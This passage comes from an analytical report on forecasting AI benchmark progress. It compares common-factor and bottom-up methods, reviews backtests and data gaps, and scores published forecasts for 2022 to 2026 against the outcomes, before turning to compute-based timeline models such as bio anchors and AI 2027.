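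Pooling does little to reduce the shared error in future growth. In the row with one year of history, it cuts the uncertainty in the benchmark's past growth rate from 0.51 to 0.36 logits a year. But if general progress could also speed up or slow down by 0.6 logits a year, pooling cuts the total uncertainty in growth only from 0.78 to 0.70. Adding more benchmarks would not reduce it much further, because all the past scores come from before any such change.

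## Which approach does better when tested on past data?

In the most direct backtest so far, common-factor forecasts were usually more accurate than bottom-up ones. The researchers fitted each method to data up to a past date and scored its predictions of what came next. The test was small, and nearly all its data came from before reasoning models. Later studies support parts of the result, but none has repeated the whole test on newer models.

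### Six routes to a score

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways to predict the best score on a benchmark. Two direct methods fit an S-curve to the record scores against either release date or training compute. The other four are two-step methods that predict a general measure of capability from date or compute, then convert it into a score. That measure is either a model's Chatbot Arena rating or the first principal component of its benchmark scores. The direct method based on release date is the only bottom-up one, because it uses just the benchmark's own history.

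Developers often train a small model on more data than is efficient, because a small model is cheaper to run. The researchers therefore replaced each model's compute figure with the least compute that would have reached the same loss under a standard scaling law.

The researchers tested the methods on the Open LLM Leaderboard's six benchmarks, using 38 models from the leaderboard that also had Arena ratings. The frontier is therefore the best open model at each date. They sorted the models by release date and split them into four groups of nine or ten. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on. This design, called an expanding window, keeps later data out of earlier forecasts. They left the benchmark being predicted out of the principal component.

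The table shows the root-mean-square error (RMSE) for frontier models. RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count for more. An RMSE of 0.10 is a typical miss of 10 percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through the Arena rating | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through the first principal component | 0.082 | 0.105 |

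Using the principal component as an intermediate step cut the error of date-based forecasts by about a third, and using the Arena rating cut it by about a quarter. For compute-based forecasts, the principal component cut the error by 12%, but the Arena rating raised it by two-thirds.

The researchers also tested how well each quantity predicts the scores of all models, including weak ones, when its value is already known. The RMSE was 0.068 for the principal component, 0.080 for the Arena rating, 0.102 for compute and 0.146 for release date. Release date predicts poorly here because a new model may be deliberately small. It is more useful for forecasting the frontier, since the best model at a later date has usually had more compute and better training methods.

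### Why an intermediate measure can help or hurt

The two-step method's extra step adds a source of error, but the method also uses more data. It fits its S-curve to every model, not only to the record-setters. If three of the first ten models set records on a benchmark, for example, the standard error of the slope is about 45% smaller with all ten models than with those three, assuming the scores are equally noisy and the models equally spread out in both cases. The component also averages five other benchmarks, so luck or special training on one of them matters less.

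Pimpale and colleagues do not explain why the Arena rating made compute-based forecasts so much worse. A likely reason is that users' votes depend on how well a developer has tuned a model for conversation. That tuning took little compute at the time but improved from year to year, so the improvement was reflected in release dates but not in compute. Arena ratings also differ somewhat from the principal component ($R^2 = 0.74$).

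An error in the predicted rating carries through to the predicted score. If 100 rating points are worth one logit on some benchmark, and the line that predicts rating from compute puts a model 80 points too low, the forecast is 31% when the true score is 50%. That line fits the full data closely, with an $R^2$ above 0.91, but in the early windows it was fitted to only a handful of frontier models. One bad window could account for much of the 0.197.

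### How much the test can show

The test includes few frontier models, and Pimpale and colleagues warn that the errors are noisy. An RMSE calculated from 20 independent errors is uncertain by about 16%, which is the size of the gap between the two best methods. The errors here are not independent, because the same few models supply the scores on all six benchmarks. The component could therefore easily have ranked above the Arena rating by chance. Their advantage over the direct date method is larger and more believable.

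Some of the test windows were only two months long. With the illustrative values used earlier for the two kinds of error, uncertainty about general progress accounts for less than 2% of the error variance on one benchmark after two months. The backtest therefore provides almost no evidence about how accurate the methods are when general progress speeds up or slows down, which is the main risk in a forecast two years ahead. The common-factor methods probably did better because their estimates of the curves were more stable.

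The six benchmarks were also alike. All consist of questions or short instructions with a single written answer, and none requires a model to work through a long task with tools. This similarity makes it easier for a principal component made from five of them to predict the sixth. The backtest doesn't show that the approach works for programming or hacking agents, to which Pimpale and colleagues later applied it in their forecasts for 2026.

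They used the Arena rating for those forecasts, although the component had done slightly better. Nearly every public frontier model had a rating, while many lacked the benchmark scores needed for the component. Ratings also do not saturate, whereas the component stops rising once models saturate its benchmarks. But a rating is only meaningful relative to the other models on the site, and those will have changed by the date of a two-year forecast.

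### Sharing skills across model families

Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, tested a common-factor method on more benchmarks and more kinds of model. They assume that a few skills determine all the scores and that every family of models gains skill from size and data in the same way. Families differ only in their starting points. For family $f$ and skill $k$,

$$\theta_{f,k} = \alpha_{f,k} + \beta_{k,1}\log s + \beta_{k,2}\log t + \beta_{k,3}\log s\,\log t$$

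where $s$ is the number of parameters, $t$ is the number of training tokens and $\alpha_{f,k}$ is the family's starting point. Each benchmark score then depends on a weighted sum of the skills. Because the $\beta$ values are the same for every family, one small model is enough to place a new family. If a company's 7-billion-parameter model is half a unit better at reasoning than a rival's, and all the models train on the same number of tokens, the method predicts the same half-unit gap between their 70-billion-parameter models. Ruan and colleagues let the slope differ between families as well, so they need several models from each.

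Polo and colleagues tested Sloth on 12 benchmarks and 30 model families. For each family, they gave it only the smallest model's scores and used it to predict those of the larger models. The most useful comparison is with a version that uses the same information on size and tokens but fits each benchmark separately. Sloth's errors were similar or lower, and its assumption of shared skills left far fewer numbers to estimate (159 with three skills, compared with 420 for the separate version).

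This is better evidence for the premise of common-factor forecasts than for their ability to predict the future. Polo and colleagues held out one family at a time, so the method could learn from families released after the one it was predicting. The method also usually needs at least one model from the family it is predicting, and a forecaster looking two years ahead has none. A version that treats all families alike doesn't need one, and it did well on some of the benchmarks.

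Reasoning skill depended mainly on model size, knowledge depended strongly on both size and data, and instruction-following improved most when developers tuned a model to follow instructions. A forecast based only on total compute would miss these differences, because doubling a model's size takes as much compute as doubling its training data.

### A comparison on the models of 2026

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, made a similar comparison with much newer models. The data come from the leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, as of 6 July 2026, and include 96 entries with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Each entry is a model at a particular reasoning setting. Zhu hid one of four benchmarks of professional or agentic work at a time and predicted its scores from either the other 11 benchmarks alone or the model's release date and scale. Errors are in standard deviations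 of the hidden benchmark's scores.

| Information used for the prediction | RMSE | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 0.741 | 46% |
| Average of the other 11 benchmarks | 0.474 | 77% |
| Three factors from the other 11 benchmarks | 0.433 | 81% |

A simple average of other benchmarks was far more useful than the date, and going from one number to three helped only a little more. That small gain appeared with linear models, which fitted best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees. Kearns found that, on older open models, a method combining shared factors with scaling laws outperformed existing methods based on observational scaling laws at predicting scores on data unlike those used for fitting.

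The models in Zhu's data all come from one snapshot, so this is again a test of how well benchmarks predict each other, not of forecasting. Someone forecasting the best model of 2028 does not know its score on any benchmark, so they would first have to forecast the average, and the table does not include errors from that step. The backtest by Pimpale and colleagues does include them, which makes it the more relevant test despite its age.

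### Which curve should a forecaster extend?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests forecasts of general capability itself, a step that Zhu's comparison leaves out. Its four measures are the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index made from several mathematics benchmarks, and one made from WeirdML. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each, including a straight line, a line with a single bend, separate lines for models with and without reasoning training, and several curves that keep accelerating. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

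The ECI test also used expanding windows. Epoch AI first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024, predicted the later values, then added one AI model to the data and repeated the process. It decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on their errors in the six months after each window.

The pair of lines gave the best predictions for three of the four measures. Reasoning models started at a higher level, and their line was two to three times as steep. A single straight line gave the best predictions for WeirdML. WeirdML allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of task. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could also have missed a real acceleration.

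The WeirdML result is evidence for bottom-up forecasting. If WeirdML scores really stayed on their old trend while the general index sped up, a forecast that converted the index into a WeirdML score would have been too high, and a forecast from WeirdML's own trend would have been right. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may be less general than it looks.

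Epoch AI compared the curves after the acceleration was visible. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to fit a separate line for reasoning models and could not have known how steep it would be. Several of the accelerating curves also fit nearly as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. These curves make similar predictions over six months, but over three years a hyperbola and a straight line give very different ones.

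### How quickly does a fitted relationship go out of date?

A common-factor forecast assumes that the link between general capability and a benchmark score will stay the same for future models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives an idea of how long such a link can last, though it tests a different kind of prediction. Scores on a saturated benchmark no longer separate models, but the models' written solutions might. The researchers had a language model compare pairs of correct solutions and pick the one it judged to come from the more capable model. They used models from the previous half-year to work out how these choices relate to capability, then estimated the capability of newer models and checked the estimates against results on harder questions.

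For models released in late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average capability of the older ones. The error grew as the reference models got older. On science questions, the error for models from early 2026 was 0.25 with reference models from late 2025 and 0.47 with those from early 2025, slightly worse than the baseline's 0.45 with the newer reference models. With reference models from 2023, the error was 10.39. That is a typical miss of 3.2 units on a scale where the weakest model of 2023 and the strongest of early 2026 are 4.4 units apart.

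Predictions also got worse when the researchers used newer models to predict the performance of older ones. This suggests that the distance between the two groups matters, not just the greater strength of the newer models. The ageing test covers only science questions and eight target models, so its exact numbers mean little.

A change in training method reduced accuracy more than the passage of time alone. The reference models for early 2025 releases came from late 2024, before reasoning training was common. On mathematics, the squared error was 0.24 for the three new models without reasoning training and 6.20 for the five with it. The method underestimated the reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Another method, based on features such as the length and wording of the solutions, had an error of 578 in the same period, against 3.41 for the baseline. Reasoning models write much longer solutions,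 and a line fitted to shorter ones probably extrapolated very poorly.

These predictions use the new models' own answers, which a real forecast would not have. If a relationship fitted to models a year older can lose most of its predictive value even with this advantage, a forecaster should refit the curves from index to score with every new generation of models. Refitting is impossible in a two-year forecast, so its intervals should be wider.

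### Why good tests are rare

A proper backtest needs a long series of models that all have the same measurements. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones from public data, but concluded that the data could not support a forecast without strong assumptions and audited the data instead. The audit covers 62 models released up to August 2026, 27 of them closed and 35 with open weights.

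Only seven of the 62 models have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. All the open models have compute estimates, but the 26 models with time horizons are all closed. Of the 27 closed models, 19 have no compute estimate, including every one from 2026. Statistical methods for missing data usually assume that the gaps are random or that other recorded facts explain them. Here the gaps reflect companies' decisions about what to disclose, which vary with a model's date and developer. A forecaster can therefore test compute against time horizons on only seven models, all from a short period.

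A benchmark can also change while keeping its name. METR has released two versions of its time-horizon test, and Costa compared the results of seven models tested on both. On a logarithmic scale, the slope between versions was 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a doubling on the old version corresponds to an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. If the two series were joined without adjustment, progress would appear to speed up at the join even if its pace had not changed.

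The choice of scale can create or remove such an effect. Six models had scores on both MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. The slope between the two was 0.98 in logits, so changing the test shifted scores by a roughly constant amount, but it was 1.31 in raw percentages. This favours logits, but six models are too few to be conclusive. Costa estimates that these comparisons could reliably detect only slopes that differ from 1 by about 25%, and that detecting a difference of 10% would take 23 to 31 models tested on both versions.

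Most of the data also come from one source, METR, whose time horizons make up 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit. The time horizons share tasks, testing procedures and a method of calculation, so an error in any of these would affect all 52, and a backtest could not detect it. The audit is not exhaustive, so the proportions depend on which models and results Costa selected.

Among other remedies, Costa recommends retesting a fixed panel of open models whenever a benchmark changes. This would link the versions and help with the missing compute data. Measuring time horizons for the 35 open models in the audit would raise the number of models with both time horizon and compute figures from 7 to 42.

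## How accurate were forecasts published in advance?

Forecasts published in advance have a mixed record. For the end of 2025, the common-factor forecast by Pimpale and colleagues and the median answer in the AI Digest survey were about equally accurate, and both were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench. Forecasts for 2022, 2024 and 2026 were mostly too low.

### Two forecasts of the end of 2025

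Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores for January 2026 from the trend in Chatbot Arena ratings. Binksmith and colleagues surveyed 421 people, whom AI Digest recruited mainly through X and its newsletter. According to Epoch AI, about three-quarters of them said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

The table gives errors in percentage points, except for RE-Bench. A minus sign means that the forecast was too low.

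| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Outcome | Error, Pimpale and colleagues | Error, survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% | +6 | +7 |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% | −16 | −20 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.40 | −0.03 |
| OSWorld | – | 60% | 72.6% | – | −13 |
| FrontierMath | – | 40% | 40.7% | – | −1 |

Both forecasts were much more accurate than a forecast of no change. A forecaster who repeated the scores given in the survey questions would have been 26 points too low on SWE-bench Verified, 47 on Cybench and 48 on OSWorld.

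Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts were slightly closer than the survey's on both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but the margins are too small to favour either approach. On Cybench, the margin was four percentage points, or about one and a half tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 set the Cybench record by solving 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic ran, according to Ajeya Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence.

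Pimpale and colleagues derived their forecasts of SWE-bench Verified and Cybench scores from the same forecast of Arena ratings. If only the ratings forecast had been wrong, both score forecasts would have been too high or both too low. One was too high and the other too low, so at least one of the curves that convert ratings into scores must have been wrong.

RE-Bench is not a fair comparison because Pimpale and colleagues fitted their forecast to METR's scores for eight models, and METR had told them that it put little effort into elicitation. They warned that their forecast of 0.73 might therefore be too low, and they made no forecast for strong elicitation. On their other two benchmarks, the forecasts for strong and weak elicitation differed by 0.5 logits on Cybench and 1.7 logits on SWE-bench Verified. The RE-Bench miss was about 0.9 logits, assuming a maximum score of 1.82, so elicitation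 could explain between about half and all of the miss.

The RE-Bench outcome is also uncertain, because the score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks. The average over all seven would match the survey's 1.1 only if the other two tasks averaged about 1.03.

### How far were the survey answers bottom-up?

Respondents could use any method they liked, and only a few dozen explained their answers. Most of the explanations concerned the particular benchmark. On OSWorld, people with high forecasts saw the tasks as engineering problems that more time and effort would solve, while people with low forecasts thought the tasks required understanding images, which is hard for language models. Epoch AI considers the argument about images overstated, since models can do much of OSWorld without a graphical interface.

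On RE-Bench, people who forecast 1.2 or more expected companies to train heavily for such tasks, while people with middling forecasts relied more on past rates of improvement. Some forecasts exceeded the estimated maximum score of 1.82, probably because those respondents had not considered that the score had a maximum. On Cybench, Epoch AI attributes the low median forecast partly to people who reasoned from the difficulty of the tasks instead of extrapolating from past scores. So the stated reasons were mostly bottom-up, but many involved no extrapolation.

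Forecasters' general views of AI progress also influenced their answers. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that answers to most questions were positively correlated, so someone who expected fast progress on one benchmark tended to expect it on others. RE-Bench forecasts were generally higher after OpenAI announced its o3 model, although the best RE-Bench score had barely changed. The people who answered after the announcement seem to have treated o3's results in mathematics and programming as evidence about AI in general, as a forecaster using a common factor would.

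The announcement also helps to explain the near-perfect FrontierMath forecast. Forecasts made before it had a median about 30 points too low, and those made afterwards had a median about 10 points too high. The combined median, 40%, fell between the two. The baseline was OpenAI's reported score of about 24% for o3, but Epoch AI's own tests decided the outcome, and o3 scored at most 18.7% on those.

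Part of the Cybench miss came from the baseline of 35%, which was outdated because o1 had already scored 45%. If respondents had started from 45% and expected the same rise in logits, the median forecast would have been 71%, and the miss would have been 11 points instead of 20.

An outdated baseline also affected the question about the combined annualised revenue (the latest month's multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's part of it dated from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would give about $22 billion from the corrected baseline, so the outdated figure explains less than half of the error. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold in the year.

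Many respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The range contained the outcome for 87% of respondents on both RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% on OSWorld, 77% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench. The average across the five benchmarks was 81%, very close to the intended 80%. For revenue, the figure was only 58%. The OSWorld figure may have been calculated before Epoch AI corrected the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%.

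### When did models pass the thresholds?

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when models would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and when they would match the human expert's score of 1 on RE-Bench. The first two forecasts in the table assume strong elicitation, and the RE-Bench forecast assumes weak elicitation.

| Threshold | Forecast date | 95% interval | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
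| SWE-bench Verified, 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 – September 2027 | Passed between February and June 2026 |
| Cybench, 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 – April 2029 | Probably passed by May 2026 |
| RE-Bench, 1.0 | December 2026 | August 2025 – May 2033 | Passed by the end of 2025, on five of seven tasks |

The forecast date for SWE-bench Verified was right to within about three months. The best score was still 80.9% in February 2026, but Claude Mythos 5 had reached 95.5% by June. The forecast of 87% for January was too high mainly because progress paused for several months. Progress then caught up, though some of that gain may reflect memorised answers, as OpenAI's audit suggests.

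The evidence on Cybench is less exact. Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 tasks that Anthropic gave it, and METR published results for that model on 8 May 2026, so the forecast was probably at least seven months too late. If an earlier model had already passed 90%, the true date could fall before the start of the interval.

All three intervals may have contained the outcome, but that is weak evidence of good calibration, partly because the RE-Bench interval was nearly eight years wide. The Cybench and RE-Bench dates both came early in their intervals, as expected if reasoning models sped up progress in a way mostly not reflected in the fitted data. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this could happen.

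Their forecasts for weak elicitation were much too slow. They expected models with simple tools to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2028. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97% in Vals AI's tests using only a command line. The set-ups differ, but simple tools no longer seem to hold models back as much as they did in 2024.

### The record before 2025

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. Professional forecasters made them on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate predictions. The table shows the first results, for June 2022. The last two benchmarks test video and image recognition.

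| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome | Error in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | −1.9 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | −0.4 |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | −0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 with deliberately misleading images | 70.4% | 66.6% | +0.2 |

The outcomes for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The 50.3% on MATH came from Minerva, a model trained on a large amount of mathematical text. Its developers published the result on the day the forecast came due, so the forecast would have looked far more accurate if the deadline had been one day earlier.

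*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares several groups' forecasts for June 2023 with the outcomes, which were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt's own forecasts were close, with medians slightly too high on MATH and somewhat too low on MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were again much too low on MMLU, with a median of about 72.5% in the summer of 2022.

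Steinhardt had published a bottom-up forecast for MATH that listed possible sources of improvement, such as better prompts, more training data and larger models, with a guess for each. Some of these sources were general. When he reviewed the result, he estimated that about 11 of the 18 points gained came from GPT-4 being larger and better trained than Minerva, and the other 7 from methods specific to this kind of problem. He attributed the MMLU gain mainly to scaling up. These rough estimates suggest that general progress can account for more than half of a one-year gain, even on a benchmark that developers target.

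The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about longer periods. Its 169 participants included experts on the topics and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong track records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

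| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would make the combination a 1-in-32,000 event. They far more likely made a single error, underestimating general AI progress, that affected all four answers. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so the AI misses did not come from a general tendency to underestimate technology.

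Across the 38 questions with known outcomes, individual participants did no better than a program that extended the current trend, and the median of their answers did not clearly beat it either. Many of the questions concerned things that change slowly, which favours such a program, so the result is weaker evidence about AI benchmark forecasts.

An analysis on the website of Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI research, found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated benchmark progress.

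### Forecasts for 2026

Most published forecasts for 2026 have been too low. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute and predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more bullish than most of the panel. The best score was already about 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

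Simple methods could have produced very different forecasts in August 2025, when GPT-5 had just scored 27%. The table extends trends from then to the end of 2026. The index rows use the FrontierMath curve from the earlier worked example.

| Method | FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Todd's forecast | 32% |
| FrontierMath's own trend, starting from o3's reported 24% in December 2024 | 34% |
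| FrontierMath's own trend, starting from 2% in November 2024 | 99% |
| Capability index rising 6 points a year (before reasoning models) | 63% |
| Capability index rising 13.1 points a year (fitted to data up to GPT-5) | 91% |

The benchmark's own history gave almost no guidance, because the answer depended on whether the trend began before or after o3. The index gave a narrower range, and even its slower trend implied a score twice as high as Todd's. This favours the common-factor approach, but less strongly than the table suggests, because the curve comes from only two models and Epoch AI estimated the index values partly from later data.

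Todd gives two reasons for his low forecasts. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also did not fully appreciate that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20% (0.7 and 0.8 in logits).

The panel also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. Todd, who had forecast 23% for 2026, reports a score of 53% at the end of 2025. The 33% and 53% figures probably differ because the benchmark's set of problems keeps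 changing.

The median expert forecast of METR's time horizon looked too low within weeks. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest tasks any model could complete 80% of the time took people 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling every 216 days. METR's 50% horizon has doubled faster than that, every 196 days over the long run and every 131 days since 2023. Doubling every 131 days would give 5.8 hours by the end of the year. Todd reports that a model had already passed three hours in April. His own forecast of six hours for the end of 2026 still looked about right in October.

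Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, made her 2026 forecasts in January. She predicted a top value of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which she converted to a FrontierMath score of about 85%. She then lowered that to about 80% because she expected progress to slow near the ceiling. For other benchmarks in the index that were far from saturation, she used the score the index implied, which is a pure common-factor forecast. Her FrontierMath forecast was much closer to the actual score than the panel's forecasts, though still too low.

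Cotra forecast that METR's 50% time horizon would be 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she explains that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours, and that she went higher in case the faster recent trend continued. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours in February. By early March she thought her forecast was clearly too low, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

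Forecasters did worst on a milestone that no benchmark measured. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium problems. Todd had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and new ones.

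Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and quickly becoming superintelligent. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had described. By July 2026 their estimate was about 75%. However, the scenario put the leading company's annualised revenue in September 2026 at $38 billion, whereas Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion.

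AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a second survey with AI Digest. The survey closed on 25 January 2026, and the outcomes will be known after 31 December. Besides single benchmarks, it covers two general measures, the top value on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the doubling time of METR's time horizon.

The prediction site Manifold has copied both questions, and its users' answers give a rough idea of what people expected. On *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, users gave a 73% chance that the index would reach at least 170, which was also where Epoch AI's trend line pointed. The top value on 1 September was 162.5, so reaching 170 by the end of the year would require a gain of about 22 points a year, compared with 14 on the recent trend. The models released in November may have closed part of the gap. On *What will be the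 METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, the median answer was just under four months, slightly shorter than the 131 days that METR measured from 2023 onwards.

### Shared surprise or task details?

Errors in the same direction on most benchmarks would suggest that forecasters misjudged general progress, while errors in different directions would suggest that they misjudged details of particular tasks. The survey's errors for 2025 were mixed, at +0.5 logits on SWE-bench Verified, −1.0 on Cybench and −0.6 on OSWorld. The errors on RE-Bench and FrontierMath were smaller than 0.1 logits.

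The average error was −0.2 logits, and individual errors typically differed from it by about 0.6. Details of the benchmarks therefore mattered more than general progress in 2025. With only five benchmarks, however, the shared error could plausibly have been between −1.0 and +0.5.

A generally bullish outlook helped some forecasters on one benchmark and hurt them on others. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project did especially well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the survey median. But Jonas Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen did worst on RE-Bench, because they expected faster progress than occurred. Epoch AI also found no significant difference in accuracy between people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 and people who expected it later.

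Forecasts for 2026 were too low on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizon, which looks more like a shared surprise, but the capability index has stayed close to its trend. FrontierMath scores rose by 3.1 logits between December 2025 and September 2026. The index rose by about 7 points between December and the start of September, which corresponds to only 1.3 logits on the FrontierMath curve. Either AI improved faster at mathematics than in general, or the curve is too flat, as Ho and colleagues suspect for hard new benchmarks. The model that scored 94% may also have had a higher index value than any model listed on 1 September.

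Forecasters who relied on the old, slower trend therefore made a shared error, while those who used the index still underestimated progress in mathematics. The 2022 errors have a similar pattern. Three of the four forecasts were too low, but the error on MATH was more than four times as large as the error on MMLU, and a specialised model caused it.

The record covers about 18 benchmark and milestone forecasts but far fewer independent tests of general progress, because each year gives only one observation of the error the forecasts share. The five years from 2022 to 2026 give five observations, and these overlap because the 2024 forecasts were made in 2022. The forecasts were not too low in every year, since the 2025 errors were mixed and the best forecasts for 2023 were about right. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, they would be too low in all five years about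 3% of the time.

There is even less evidence about which approach is more accurate. The forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues can be compared with the survey's on only two benchmarks, and on each, both forecasts were off in the same direction by similar amounts.

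## What does each approach say about AI doing real work?

A benchmark forecast predicts a score, but people who plan for AI usually want to know when it could do a job. To estimate that, a common-factor forecaster picks the level of general capability at which AI could do the work and predicts when models will reach it. A bottom-up forecaster lists the skills the work needs and estimates how long AI will take to acquire each one.

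An AI system that can do a job must also be deployed before it does that job. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, treat capability, deployment and the transformation of society as separate stages. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to deploy the machines. Most long-range forecasts cover only capability.

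### Dating AI from compute

The purest common-factor forecast, Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), uses no benchmarks. It tries to predict when we will have transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Using a method usually called "biological anchors", Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system from several comparisons with biology, including the computing power of the human brain and all the computation that animal brains did during evolution. As Epoch AI explains, she spread 90% of her probability over these anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. She then projected the growth of effective compute to find when it would reach each anchor. Her median was around 2050.

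That date now looks too late, mainly because effective compute grew faster than she expected. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra expected growth of 3.6 times a year, and Epoch AI's later estimate was 10.7 times. Her projections of spending and chip prices were close. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year and Epoch AI at about 200%. (The estimate by Ho and colleagues, a sixfold gain each year, is higher still.)

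This error mattered so much because the forecast date is sensitive to the growth rate. Suppose transformative AI needs a trillion times as much effective compute as the best model of 2020. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, developers reach that level in about 22 years. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, they reach it in about 12. An anchor that is wrong by a factor of 100 moves the date by less than four years, even at the slower rate.

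Cotra took her figure for algorithmic progress mostly from a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed for the same result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress on transformative AI, because researchers could not optimise for it directly as they could for a narrow benchmark. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

Two critics at the time did better than most. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a new paradigm would make the calculation irrelevant and bring the date forward. The date did come forward, though no such paradigm has appeared. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the report depended on one or two uncertain numbers. Astral Codex Ten considers this right in spirit, although Nostalgebraist's main worry was chip prices.

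Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the method added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. With Epoch AI's growth rates, the same calculation gives 2030. This suggests that the method's structure was sounder than its inputs, though it isn't a successful prediction because it uses data from after the original forecast. The method still doesn't indicate which jobs AI will do first. It assumes that a system with enough effective compute will have all the necessary skills, which is reasonable in Burnham's deep world but doubtful in his contingent one.

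### The two models behind *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* relies on a forecast of when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder". Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) define this in *Timelines Forecast* as a system that can do all the coding work of the company's best engineer, 30 times as fast and cheaply enough to run 30 copies per human engineer. They estimated the date in two ways.

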